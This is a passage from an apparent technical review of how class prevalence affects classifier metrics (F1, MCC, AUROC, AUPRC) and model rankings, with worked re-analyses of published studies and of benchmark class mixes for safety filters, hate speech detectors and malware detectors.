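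Tuning the threshold on a sample with few positives also inflates scores. In 1,000 simulations at 2.5% prevalence, the best MCC averaged 0.525 when the sample had about 12 positives and 0.418 when it had about 3,200. The tuned threshold varied widely from sample to sample. A threshold tuned at one prevalence can also fail at another, as has happened in medical imaging.

### Events as rare as one in a million

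Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, tested much lower prevalences, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000,000. The simulation drew scores between 0 and 1 from two fixed distributions, one for positives and one for negatives, and found the best threshold in each of 2,000 runs per setting. With moderately separated classes, the F1-optimal threshold ranged from 0.552 to 0.992 and the MCC-optimal threshold from 0.532 to 0.992, and both rose as events became rarer. With well-separated classes, both ranged from 0.426 to 0.842.

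These thresholds rise while Holzmann and Klar's probability thresholds fall, but the two results agree. Holzmann and Klar's probabilities are adjusted for each new prevalence, whereas Nikolopoulos's scores stay fixed. A given score therefore always corresponds to the same density ratio, and the threshold rises as more evidence is required.

Each run had only 100 positives, or 20 at the rarest levels, and the resulting sampling noise widens the reported ranges. Without that noise, the F1-optimal threshold for the moderately separated distributions rises from 0.62 when one case in 100 is positive to 0.87 when one in a million is, and the MCC-optimal threshold rises from 0.63 to 0.92. These shifts are smaller than the reported ranges suggest. Recall at the F1-optimal threshold drops from 54% to about 5% over the same change in prevalence.

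Nikolopoulos accepts that rising thresholds are correct when each kind of error has a fixed cost. The objection is that in fields such as bank supervision, the cost of missing an event grows as the event gets rarer, roughly in proportion to 1/π. The proposed replacement metric is

TPR / [α · FPR + (1 − α)]

where the user picks α between 0 and 1. Prevalence does not appear in it, so its best threshold doesn't drift. But it is a familiar metric in disguise. Dividing top and bottom by α gives the F-score's slope with ℓ = (1 − α)/α, so it ranks classifiers exactly as F1 would at a prevalence of 1 − α. With α = 0.5, it gives the same ranking as the skew-insensitive F1 that Flach proposed in 2003. Choosing α amounts to choosing a prevalence, and the smallest value that Nikolopoulos tests, 0.1, corresponds to 90% positives.

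### The area under the ROC curve

Another option is to score the whole ROC curve. The area under it (AUROC) is the average TPR over all false positive rates (FPR) from 0 to 1. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Under prior shift, TPR and FPR don't depend on prevalence, so neither does AUROC, and its ranking of models stays the same. Holzmann and Klar's model has an AUROC of 0.92 at every prevalence. For Nikolopoulos's moderately separated classes, the true AUROC is also constant, at 0.976. Nikolopoulos reports that AUROC climbs towards 1 as events become rare, but the spread in the reported values comes from small numbers of positives.

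AUROC averages over operating points that nobody would use. At 1% prevalence, an FPR of 20% means about 20 false alarms for every actual positive, and four fifths of the ROC curve's horizontal axis lies beyond that point. *The Representation of Meaningful Precision, and Accuracy* (2024) notes that a classifier with an AUROC of 0.9 can have a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 0.1.

Defenders of AUC reply that this is a reason to look at the relevant part of the curve. *AUC is not the problem*, a response to critics of AUROC in education research, says that easy fixes exist when some thresholds matter more than others. One is to measure the area over a limited range of false positive rates, although *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* objects that a partial area loses AUC's simple interpretation as a probability.

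### The area under the precision-recall curve

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it (AUPRC) is a common alternative when positives are rare. Unlike AUROC, it depends on prevalence, because precision does. The formula for precision in terms of TPR, FPR and π converts the precision measured at one prevalence to its value at another, for each level of recall. To check this, Williams used a logistic regression's results on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives to predict the curve for ten negatives per positive. The prediction closely matched the curve measured on 500 positives and 5,000 negatives.

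For Holzmann and Klar's model, AUPRC is about 0.92 when half the cases are positive and 0.27 when 1% are. The AUPRC ranking of two models can also reverse as prevalence falls, unless one has the lower FPR at every recall, because it then has the higher precision at every recall, whatever the prevalence. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) uses this to prove that no score has a higher AUPRC than the density ratio.

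Many researchers hold that AUPRC is simply the better metric for imbalanced data. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, set out to refute this. They first put the two areas in the same form. Set the threshold at the score of each positive case in turn, and average over these thresholds:

- AUROC = 1 − average of FPR
- AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · average of (FPR / q)

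AUROC and AUPRC both penalize false positives, but AUPRC divides the penalty by q, the share of all cases flagged at a given threshold. False positives near the top of the list, where q is small, therefore count for more in AUPRC.

If ten cases are ranked by score, with positives in second and tenth place, swapping either the first two cases or the last two moves a positive up one place and raises AUROC from 0.44 to 0.50. Average precision, the usual estimate of AUPRC, rises from 0.35 to 0.60 when the first two are swapped, but only to 0.36 when the last two are.

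Correcting a mistake higher in a ranked list raises average precision more in the usual case, where precision falls down the list. McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that the higher correction always raises AUPRC more, which is too strong for average precision. Moving a positive up one place from rank k raises average precision in proportion to the precision at rank k divided by k − 1, so a lower correction can help more if precision is higher there. In a list of nine negatives, nine positives, a negative and a positive, swapping the items at ranks 19 and 20 raises average precision more than twice as much as swapping those at ranks 9 and 10.

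When the data mix groups with different prevalences, most of the top scores belong to the group with more positives, so AUPRC's emphasis on the top of the list mainly rewards improvements in that group. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with 5% and 1% positives and repeatedly picked the best of 15 random reshufflings of the scores. Picking by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, while picking by AUPRC improved it in the 5% group and worsened it in the 1% group. On four real datasets the effect was mild, and mixed where the groups' prevalences were similar, but it grew with the gap between them.

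They advise using AUROC to compare models in general and where missed cases are serious, and AUPRC where false positives are serious and only the top of the list matters, as when chemists choose a few molecules for expensive tests. They argue that the choice should depend on how the model is used, not on class imbalance. But if each kind of error has a fixed loss, the two are connected, because the density ratio at the loss-minimising threshold is proportional to (1 − π)/π. Rarer positives therefore push the useful thresholds towards the top of the list. Weighting all ranking mistakes equally is then no more neutral than giving more weight to those near the top.

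An automated search of 1.5 million papers and a manual search together found 424 that made the claim for AUPRC. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. *VAE-Inf* (2026), on detecting rare cases such as card fraud, still prefers AUPRC on the grounds that abundant normal cases can dominate AUROC. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* rejects a related argument, that AUROC overestimates performance on imbalanced data. AUPRC is usually lower than AUROC because it measures something different.

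Holzmann and Klar recommend plotting the ROC curve first and then adding precision-recall curves for the prevalences expected in use. A single AUPRC depends on the prevalence of the test set without showing it, and that prevalence may be an accident of sampling.

### An MCC without a threshold

*SoftMCC* (Canay, 2026) computes MCC from predicted probabilities without a threshold. A case with a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a flagged case and 0.3 of an unflagged one, and the usual MCC formula uses these fractional counts. If all the probabilities are 0 or 1, the result is the ordinary MCC. If the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, SoftMCC equals the Brier skill score, which measures how much smaller a model's squared error is than that of always predicting π. It then also equals the average probability given to positives minus the average given to negatives. Calibrated probabilities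 for positives fall as positives become rarer, so SoftMCC still depends on prevalence.

Canay compared SoftMCC with six other ways of choosing among models, on 18 imbalanced settings with 12 repeated data splits each. SoftMCC gave the most repeatable rankings, with an average agreement between splits of 0.659 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its lead was statistically clear only over AUPRC and over MCC at a fixed threshold of 0.5. When related datasets were counted as one, it was clear only over MCC at 0.5. The models SoftMCC selected did no better on test data than those the other methods selected. Its rankings also changed when Canay rescaled the models' probabilities without altering the order of the cases, which does not affect AUROC or AUPRC.

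## How often do rankings change in simulations and published results?

A reversal occurs when one metric ranks two classifiers in opposite orders at two prevalences, and a disagreement occurs when two metrics rank them in opposite orders on the same test set. Judges A and B show both. Their order under F1 reverses at a prevalence of 11.5%, and F1 and MCC disagree about them at the test set's prevalence of 8.3%. Two metrics with the same crossover prevalence would both show reversals but never disagree, so counts of reversals and disagreements are not interchangeable.

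Any paper that reports two metrics for the same classifiers may contain disagreements, where the metrics rank the classifiers differently. In software defect prediction, F1 and MCC disagree on about 22% of published comparisons. Reversals, where a change in prevalence changes the ranking under a single metric, are harder to count, and the experiments that come closest to measuring them change something else along with the prevalence.

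### One data set at 156 prevalences

Li started from the records of 6,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, of whom 2,775 reoffended. To lower the prevalence, Li removed 30 randomly chosen reoffenders and added 30 randomly chosen people who had not reoffended, and did this 76 times. To raise it, Li made 79 swaps in the other direction. Including the original, this made 156 data sets of the same size, with prevalences from 8% to 83%.

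On each of 156 data sets, Li used 18 metrics to rank five models and a random guesser. The models were logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, which both separate the classes with a straight boundary, a random forest, gradient boosting, and k-nearest neighbors, which labels a case by a vote among the most similar training cases. The table gives the variance of each model's rank across the data sets. A model whose rank never changed would have a variance of 0, and ranking all six at random on each data set would give each a variance of about 2.9.

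| Metric | Gradient boosting | Random forest | Logistic regression | Linear discriminant | k-nearest neighbors | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| MCC | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 1.34 | 0.91 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.31 | 0.92 |
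| F1 | 1.26 | 1.77 | 2.21 | 1.97 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

Li concludes that metrics less influenced by prevalence rank models more consistently, and that AUROC is the most consistent. The table's results for accuracy and balanced accuracy don't fit the first conclusion. A prior shift can reverse rankings by accuracy but not by balanced accuracy, yet the accuracy ranking was more consistent. The variance of 0.92 for balanced accuracy must come entirely from changes in the classifiers and from sampling noise.

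The classifiers changed with prevalence, because their recall rose from almost 0 at the lowest prevalence to almost 1 at the highest, whereas a fixed classifier's recall would stay the same under a prior shift. Li evidently retrained the models on each data set, using 80% of the cases for training and 20% for testing, and kept the threshold at a probability of 0.5. As the previous section showed, a case needs stronger evidence to pass that threshold when positives are rarer, so each model's operating point moved down its ROC curve as prevalence fell.

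The 0.5 threshold probably also explains why accuracy did well. That threshold is ideal for accuracy when the probabilities are accurate, so the models were always near their best accuracy. The best threshold for F1 is much lower at low prevalence, where the models flagged almost nobody at 0.5. The guesser, which flags a share of cases equal to the prevalence, has an F1 of about 0.08 when 8% of cases are positive, which can beat a trained model with a recall near 0. The guesser's rank had a variance of 1.65 under F1 and at most 0.03 under the other five metrics.

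Sampling noise adds to the variance, since a test set held about 1,240 records, of which only about 100 were positive at the lowest prevalence. The data set with the fewest positives contained 5,719 records of people who had not reoffended, but the original data had only 3,439, so many were copies. Copies of the same record could land in both the training and test data, which can favor models that memorize individual cases, such as random forests. Li's significance tests are also weaker evidence than they seem, since each data set shares all but 30 of its records with the next one.

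Li's design therefore shows how much a ranking changes when every model is rebuilt for each new population and the threshold stays at 0.5. People often work this way, so it is useful to know that AUROC was the steadiest metric. But the design can't show how often two finished classifiers would swap places. On Holzmann and Klar's credit records, gradient boosting fell from first to last under F0.5 as positives became rarer. That result has the same limitation, because Holzmann and Klar also chose new thresholds at the lower prevalence.

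### Reversals in a gene-network benchmark

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking*, counted ranking reversals directly. The benchmarked methods try to infer from single-cell measurements which genes regulate which others. Each method scores candidate pairs of genes, and a pair counts as positive if a reference database lists it. Researchers can evaluate all pairs, only pairs that start from a known regulator, or only pairs that link a known regulator to a known target. Narrower candidate sets tend to have a larger share of positives.

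Kendiukhov compared six methods on three tissues. Switching the candidate set reversed 22 of 135 pairwise comparisons (16.3%, 95% confidence interval 11.0% to 23.4%), whereas random reordering would reverse half. One switch reversed 6 of 15 pairs in immune tissue, while another reversed none in kidney tissue. Among choices that have little to do with prevalence, changing the tissue reversed 19.3% of comparisons, changing the reference database reversed 32.1%, and changing the way gene names were matched reversed none of 165.

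Kendiukhov attributes the 22 reversals to changes in how well the methods discriminate in the new candidate set, and none of them to the change in prevalence. The calculation guarantees that prevalence can't explain a reversal, because it writes the gap between two methods' scores as the prevalence multiplied by a normalized gap, and changing a positive multiplier can't change the gap's sign. Real metrics aren't proportional to prevalence in this way. Rankings by AUPRC, Kendiukhov's example of a metric, can reverse under a pure prior shift, as the previous section showed, and this calculation would count such a reversal as a change in discrimination.

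The explanation may still be mostly right, but narrowing the candidates removes negatives that may be easier or harder than those that remain, so the methods' false positive rates probably change too. The 16.3% is therefore the rate when prevalence and case mix change together, as they do in practice when one benchmark uses a broader pool of negatives than another.

### F1 against MCC in software defect prediction

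Defect prediction programs flag the parts of a software system that are likely to contain bugs. Yao and Shepperd (2020), in *Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance*, searched for refereed studies that reported both F1 and MCC for the same classifiers on the same data. The eight studies that qualified covered 112 data sets and contained 4,017 pairwise comparisons. F1 and MCC favored different classifiers in 927 of the comparisons (23%).

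Yao and Shepperd found more disagreements on data sets with closer to 50% defective components, though the link was weak (rank correlation 0.24). They had expected more disagreement on the most imbalanced data sets. The share of defective components ranged from 0.4% to 95.6%, with a median of about 13.5%.

Lavazza and Morasca (2022), in *Comparing φ and the F-measure as performance metrics for software-related classifications*, offer an explanation (φ is another name for MCC). They prove that the two metrics tend to rank a pair of classifiers alike when positives are rare. They do it by expressing MCC in terms of F1, the prevalence π and the share of cases flagged q, which works out as

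MCC = [F1 · (π + q)/2 − πq] / √[πq(1 − π)(1 − q)]

When π and q are both small, the product πq in the numerator and the factors 1 − π and 1 − q hardly matter, and what remains is

MCC ≈ F1 · (π + q) / (2√(πq))

The factor multiplying F1 is 1 if the classifier flags as many cases as there are positives, 1.06 if it flags twice as many, and 1.25 if it flags four times as many. So the classifier with the higher F1 also has the higher MCC, unless the two flag very different numbers of cases or their F1 scores are close. On balanced data the term πq is large, and a rule that flags everything has an F1 of 0.667 but an MCC of 0.

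Whether F1 and MCC disagree depends more on the size of the difference between two classifiers than on the class mix. Yao and Shepperd sorted the comparisons by the absolute difference in F1 and split them into thirds, and did the same in a larger follow-up, *The impact of using biased performance metrics on software defect prediction research* (2021). The table gives the share of comparisons on which F1 and MCC disagree, calculated from the printed counts.

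| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 8 | 38 |
| Comparisons | 4,017 | 12,471 |
| Smallest F1 differences | 34% | 33% |
| Middle third | 21% | 21% |
| Largest F1 differences | 14% | 11% |
| All comparisons | 23% | 22% |

The follow-up found almost the same overall rate, with 2,737 disagreements in 12,471 comparisons (21.95%). It isn't an independent check, because its 38 studies include seven of the original eight. Four large studies supply about half of the comparisons. Yao and Shepperd give a confidence interval of 21.9% to 22.0%, which is far too narrow. The interval would be 21.2% to 22.7% even if all the comparisons were independent, and they aren't, because comparisons from the same table share classifiers and data.

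The articles contain two other arithmetic errors. The 2021 article states that an F1 difference below 0.031 is as likely as not to point the wrong way, but it mistakes odds of 0.5 for a probability of 0.5. One in three comparisons in that group disagrees. The 2020 article reports that the odds of disagreement are 4.36 times as high for the smallest differences as for the largest, but its counts give a ratio of 3.2.

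Many of the differences between classifiers are small. In the 2021 collection, the median gap between two classifiers is 0.060 on F1 and 0.068 on MCC. About a sixth of the disagreements involve an F1 gap of less than 0.01, which is effectively a tie. The remaining 2,311 disagreements make up 18.5% of all comparisons, so near-ties explain only a small part of the result.

Disagreements between F1 and MCC show that the choice of metric matters, but not which metric is right, and MCC depends on prevalence too. The counts therefore don't support Yao and Shepperd's claim that the disagreements are errors caused by F1, which they consider biased. The case against F1 is stronger where a classifier does worse than chance. One of the eight studies reported almost perfect F1 scores but MCCs of about 0 or below on a data set with more than 95% defective components, where flagging every component would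 have done about as well.

*On the Use of Evaluation Measures for Defect Prediction Studies* (2022) found that evaluation measures ranked the models differently in 82% or 85% of cases, depending on the statistical criterion. These figures are much higher than a fifth of comparisons partly because they count whole rankings rather than pairs of models. A ranking of five models contains ten pairs, and it changes if any one of them swaps. If each pair had an independent 22% chance of swapping, the whole ranking would change 92% of the time, or 77% of the time with four models. Pairs aren't independent, so this is only a rough check, but it shows that a fifth of pairs can swap in the same data where most rankings change.

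Neither figure measures how often the top-ranked model changes. On Li's original data, at a prevalence of 45%, F1 and MCC order two of the ten pairs of trained models differently, but only among the bottom three models. Both metrics rank gradient boosting first and the random forest second, so someone choosing a single model would pick the same one with either metric.

### Five classifiers on 62 patients

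In the best-known example of F1 and MCC disagreeing on real data, the two metrics rank different classifiers first. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, trained five classifiers to tell 40 colon cancer patients from 22 healthy people by gene activity. The cancer patients were the positive class and made up 64.5% of the sample. Chicco and Jurman averaged the scores over ten runs with random splits.

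| Classifier | Recall | Specificity | MCC | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.85 | 0.69 | **0.55** | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Decision tree | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| k-nearest neighbors | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.48 | **0.87** | **0.80** |
| Linear SVM | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Radial SVM | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

K-nearest neighbors ranks first on F1 and accuracy, and gradient boosting ranks first on MCC. Chicco and Jurman prefer the MCC ranking because k-nearest neighbors correctly classified only about half of the healthy people, which its F1 and accuracy don't show.

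The two classifiers in the table seem to have been tested on sets with different shares of cancer patients. Accuracy is the average of recall and specificity weighted by prevalence, so the three printed averages determine the prevalence. For k-nearest neighbors, 0.80 = 0.92π + 0.52(1 − π) gives π = 70%. The same calculation gives 56% for gradient boosting. With these prevalences, the formula for F1 gives 0.87 and 0.81, exactly the printed values. Such a difference can easily happen if each classifier gets its own random splits and a test set has only about 12 people.

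This isn't proof, because averages over ten splits satisfy these formulas only approximately. But rounding alone doesn't explain the difference, since the rounded scores are consistent with a prevalence of 50% to 62.5% for gradient boosting and 67.5% to 72.5% for k-nearest neighbors. The next table uses the printed recall and specificity to recalculate the scores as if every classifier had been tested at the full data set's prevalence of 64.5%.

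| Classifier | Implied prevalence | F1 at 64.5% | Accuracy at 64.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 56% | 0.841 | **0.793** |
| Decision tree | 63% | 0.834 | 0.774 |
| k-nearest neighbors | 70% | **0.842** | 0.778 |
| Linear SVM | 70% | 0.812 | 0.743 |
| Radial SVM | 59% | 0.785 | 0.697 |

At the same prevalence, gradient boosting leads on accuracy and ties with k-nearest neighbors on F1. The linear SVM, which was joint second on F1, drops to fourth, which is also its rank on MCC. Most of the published disagreement between the metrics therefore disappears. The example, usually cited as evidence about which metric to trust, may be better evidence that comparing F1 scores from test sets with different class mixes is unsafe.

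Chicco and Jurman's table is weak evidence about the classifiers. On a 12-person test set, classifying one more patient correctly raises accuracy by about eight percentage points. They left out the standard deviations to keep the table simple. They also trained gradient boosting and the decision tree on 80% of the patients, but the other three classifiers on 60%, because those needed a separate set for tuning.

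### Experiments of 2025 and 2026 that vary the class mix

Several recent experiments cover a wide range of prevalences, but most of them don't report how classifiers rank. In *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) studied the detection of anomalies such as defective products or attacks on a water plant. They took the share of anomalies in ten real test settings, from 0.19% to 90%, and calculated AUROC, AUPRC, F1 and MCC for every combination of TPR and specificity at each share. Each metric forms a surface over the square of TPR and specificity values, and the surfaces can be compared.

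The comparison measures how closely the metrics' surfaces correlate. It involves no actual detectors, so it can't give a rate of reversals or disagreements. All four metrics correlate highly when 10% to 28% of the cases are anomalies. The correlations weaken when anomalies are rarer than about 6%, and F1 and AUROC then agree least. When anomalies are the majority, AUROC and MCC still correlate at 0.983. "AUROC" here amounts to balanced accuracy, because the area under the ROC curve at a single operating point is the average of TPR and specificity.

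This does not necessarily contradict the finding that F1 and MCC disagree less when positives are rare, because the two studies measure disagreement differently. Hermary and colleagues correlate the metrics' values and give equal weight to every part of the square, including detectors that get only 5% of each class right. Yao and Shepperd count swapped pairs among published classifiers.

The list of data sets shows how arbitrary a benchmark's prevalence can be. In MVTec, a collection of photographs of industrial products, 73% of the test images contain a defect but only 3.3% of the pixels are defective, so the prevalence depends on whether a leaderboard scores images or pixels. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, where nine of the ten image classes count as anomalies, random predictions get an AUPRC of 0.90.

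*CLIMB* (2025) is a benchmark of methods for training classifiers on imbalanced tabular data. One of these methods, random undersampling, discards cases of the larger class before training. On the mildly imbalanced data sets, it raises average balanced accuracy from 72.1 to 73.3 but lowers F1 from 72.0 to 70.4 and average precision from 51.0 to 49.4. This disagreement between metrics is expected, since undersampling makes a model flag more cases at the same threshold. The averages don't show on how many individual data sets the metrics disagreed.

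*When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) ran 2,025 model fits on 45 tasks with 1.5 to 178 negatives per positive. On average, tuning the threshold raised F1 by 0.120 on tasks with 15 to 40 negatives per positive and by 0.045 on tasks with more than 100, but lowered it by 0.009 on tasks with fewer than five. The 0.120 gain is twice the median F1 gap between published defect predictors, so a ranking on those tasks could easily depend on which classifiers had tuned thresholds. But each task is a different data set with its own size and difficulty, so the design can't isolate the effect of prevalence.

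Nikolopoulos varied prevalence within one real dataset by keeping 42,014 negatives and cutting the positives from 2,986 to 42, but the result concerns thresholds rather than rankings. Across the five prevalences, the best threshold moved by 0.55 for F1 and 0.64 for MCC, compared with 0.17 for balanced accuracy. Some of that movement must come from the smallest sample, which had only 42 positives.

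### Why invented examples can't supply a rate

Much of the literature on metrics relies on invented confusion matrices, which can show that a reversal is possible and explain why it happens. Baygin and colleagues say that their own scenarios describe mechanisms and don't measure how often those mechanisms affect published results. The same limit applies to the six invented examples in Chicco and Jurman's article and to their scatterplot of all 21,084,251 confusion matrices possible with 500 cases, where F1 and MCC have a correlation of 0.78. That correlation gives every matrix equal weight, although real classifiers produce some more often than others.

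The choice of what to draw from can settle the answer. Suppose two operating points land anywhere in ROC space with equal probability. The chance that accuracy orders them differently at a 50% prevalence and at a lower one with c negatives per positive is

1/4 − 1/(3c) + 1/(12c²)

At 10% prevalence, c is 9 and accuracy reverses 21% of the pairs. If all the points lie instead on one model's ROC curve, one point in each pair has higher recall and the other has higher specificity, so accuracy reverses every pair at some prevalence. If each classifier dominates the next, accuracy reverses none.

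*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) measures how well a metric's ranking matches the ranking by total cost at each point on a grid of prevalences and cost ratios. Each classifier it ranks flags a fixed number of cases at random, and the set covers every possible number. Kappa and MCC give such classifiers scores scattered around 0, so the rankings they produce are mostly noise. The match with cost could be very different for classifiers that perform better than chance.

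Measuring how often rankings reverse requires real classifiers, held fixed while only the prevalence changes. None of the experiments above meets all these conditions, but new experiments aren't needed. Under a prior shift, a classifier's confusion matrix at one prevalence determines its scores at every other, so the matrices behind published tables would be enough. Yao and Shepperd ask researchers to publish these matrices, though their aim is to let readers calculate metrics missing from a paper.

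## What goes wrong when a benchmark's class mix differs from that in use?

Judge A scores higher than judge B on accuracy, F1, kappa and MCC when half the responses are violations, but B scores higher on all four when 1% are. In 100,000 responses from a balanced benchmark, A finds 9,639 more violations than B and raises 3,490 more false alarms. In 100,000 responses from a platform with 1% violations, A finds only 193 more violations and raises 6,910 more false alarms, about 36 for each extra violation. Someone who used the balanced benchmark to choose a judge for this platform would pick A, which raises almost twice as many false alarms as B.

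### How a test set gets its class mix

Benchmark builders seldom take a test set's class mix from real use. When positives are rare, they often keep all of them and discard most of the negatives, as Brabec and Machlica (2018) describe in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*. Others balance the classes deliberately. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built *EMBER2024*, a benchmark for malware detectors, by drawing equal numbers of malicious and benign files from each of 64 weeks. The last 12 weeks form the test set, with 303,000 files of each kind. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) evaluates its text filters for language models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records.

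Some test sets have almost no negatives. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, uses a benchmark of 520 adversarial prompts, of which 505 count as crime-related and none is safe. Tuning the thresholds for F1 lowers the crime threshold to 0.025, because flagging everything scores an F1 of 0.985 in that category. *Baszta* treats the resulting headline score as a stress test of recall and recommends other thresholds for real use. The recommended thresholds flag 5.5% of safe text, so if 1% of the text were unsafe, at least 84% of the flags would be false.

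A random sample of real traffic has the same class mix as real use, but most of the labeling effort goes into negatives. For *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), annotators labeled 240,000 random tweets from a single day. On average 0.7% were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. *NaijaHate* (2024), an earlier study of Nigerian tweets, found 0.16%, compared with 31% in the English data sets used to train and test hate speech detectors. *TWGuard* (2026), on a safety filter for Taiwan, reports that 7.2% of its real-world Taiwanese data is unsafe.

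| Task | Share of positives in a benchmark | Closest measured share in use |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech detection | 31% (English research data sets) | 0.7% of tweets in *HateDay* |
| Safety filters | 50% (*Beyond Red-Teaming*) | 7.2% of the data in *TWGuard* |
| Malware detection | 50% (*EMBER2024*) | often under 0.1% of network traffic, according to Brabec and Machlica |

The malware comparison is rough because its 0.1% figure comes from intrusion detection, which examines network traffic rather than files. But the gaps in the other two rows are also large, about sevenfold for safety filters and more than fortyfold for hate speech.

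### Thirty medical tasks, from balanced to ten to one

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured how much a classifier's score on a balanced test set can differ from its score in use. They collected 30 public medical imaging tasks, including X-rays, brain scans and endoscopy images, and trained neural networks on each. They scored the networks on a class-balanced development set and then on held-out images, subsampled so that the most common class was between 1 and 10 times as frequent as the rarest.

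At a ratio of 10 to 1, F1 differed from its development value by up to 0.46, MCC by up to 0.32 and accuracy by up to 0.18. Large shifts like these can occur with no change in the classifier, as the first section showed.

Godau and colleagues repeated the comparison after recalibrating the networks, which means adjusting their predicted probabilities to the new prevalence. The largest differences for F1 and MCC fell to 0.35 and 0.27, but the largest for accuracy rose to 0.41. Recalibration pushes a weak network towards always giving the common answer, which scores 0.50 on a balanced two-class test and 0.91 at 10 to 1, a difference of 0.41. The rise therefore isn't a sign of worse decisions, and recalibration cut the error rate by 25% on average.

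Thresholds that Godau and colleagues tuned on the balanced set did not transfer either. For Holzmann and Klar's simulated model, described in an earlier section, the threshold that maximizes F1 on balanced data gives an F1 of only 0.08 when 1% of cases are positive. The same model reaches 0.32 with the best threshold for that prevalence.

Godau and colleagues first estimate the prevalence in use, for instance from medical records. They then refit the probabilities, weighting each class by its expected share in use divided by its share in the calibration data. The refit also needs a separate offset for each class. Temperature scaling, the usual method, only divides all of a network's outputs by one number, and it left the probabilities increasingly wrong as the class mix shifted. The procedure needs no labeled images from the new hospital, but they still advise checking the result on some.

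Few researchers do any of this. Of 53 papers that used the same data between 2020 and early 2023, one mentioned recalibration, and about three quarters did not report how scores were turned into decisions.

The study compares each network with itself, so it measures changes in scores, not rankings. Its most extreme class mix is also much less imbalanced than that of tweets, of which 0.7% are hateful.

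### Comparing scores from different test sets

Chemists use models that predict a compound's properties, such as whether it is toxic, from its structure, and they often test one model on several collections of compounds. In *Mind your prevalence!*, Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024) warn that differences in prevalence can make comparisons across such collections misleading. In one of their invented examples, a model has lower sensitivity and specificity on an external test set than on an internal one with a different prevalence, yet its accuracy, kappa and MCC are all higher.

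A second example goes in the opposite direction. A model is tested on 2,000 compounds, and then only on the 1,000 that resemble its training data closely enough for its predictions to be meaningful. The selection happens to raise the share of positives from 60% to 90%. The table adds accuracy, balanced accuracy and kappa to the figures Guesné and colleagues report.

| | All 2,000 compounds | The 1,000 within the model's scope |
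|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 60% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 0.680 | 0.710 |
| Specificity | 0.850 | 0.890 |
| Accuracy | 0.748 | 0.728 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.502 | 0.284 |
| MCC | 0.520 | 0.377 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.765 | 0.800 |
| Balanced MCC | 0.538 | 0.610 |

The model does better on both classes in the right-hand column, but a chemist who looked only at MCC would conclude that it had got worse. Read from right to left, the table shows the same pattern as the external test set, with both error rates getting worse while accuracy, kappa and MCC improve.

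Real benchmarks have the same problem. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product had detected at first. To test detectors on these files, the researchers added the benign files of the same type from the main test set. The resulting PDF set has 805 malicious files and 6,000 benign ones, so 11.8% are positive. The set of 64-bit Windows programs has 814 malicious files and 60,000 benign ones, so only 1.3% are positive.

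You can't tell which kind of malware is harder to find from the AUPRCs of the PDF detector (0.78) and the 64-bit Windows detector (0.47), because the Windows mix has about ten times as many benign files per malicious one. With the same error rates, a detector whose precision is 0.90 on the PDF mix would have a precision of 0.48 on the Windows mix. Joyce and colleagues single out the Windows files as particularly hard to detect, but the Windows detector has the higher AUROC, 0.950 to 0.907.

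Joyce and colleagues also tested their main detector on 2,709 files from malware families absent from its training data, together with all 303,000 benign test files. The AUPRC was 0.899, compared with 0.997 on the full test set. They conclude that new families are harder to detect, which may well be true, but some of the drop would have happened with familiar malware too, because positives make up 0.9% of the files in this test and 50% in the full one.

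Averages over several benchmarks have the same problem. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes another safety filter, compares models by their average F1 over seven benchmarks. Suppose each of the two judges keeps its own error rates across three benchmarks, in which violations make up 50%, 8.3% and 1% of the examples.

| Share of violations | F1 of judge A | F1 of judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.797 | 0.690 |
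| 8.3% | 0.452 | 0.472 |
| 1% | 0.094 | 0.126 |
| Average | 0.448 | 0.429 |

B wins on two of the three benchmarks, but A has the higher average F1. F1 scores and the gaps between classifiers both shrink as positives become rare, so the balanced benchmark determines the ranking by average. Adding another balanced benchmark would widen A's lead, while adding two more benchmarks with 1% violations would put B ahead.

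*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) deals with a related problem, how to average a language model's failure rates over kinds of harm. A 1% failure rate causes far more failures in use if the category of request is common than if it is rare. The paper therefore multiplies each failure rate by how often that kind of request appears in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

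### Recomputing a score at the prevalence in use

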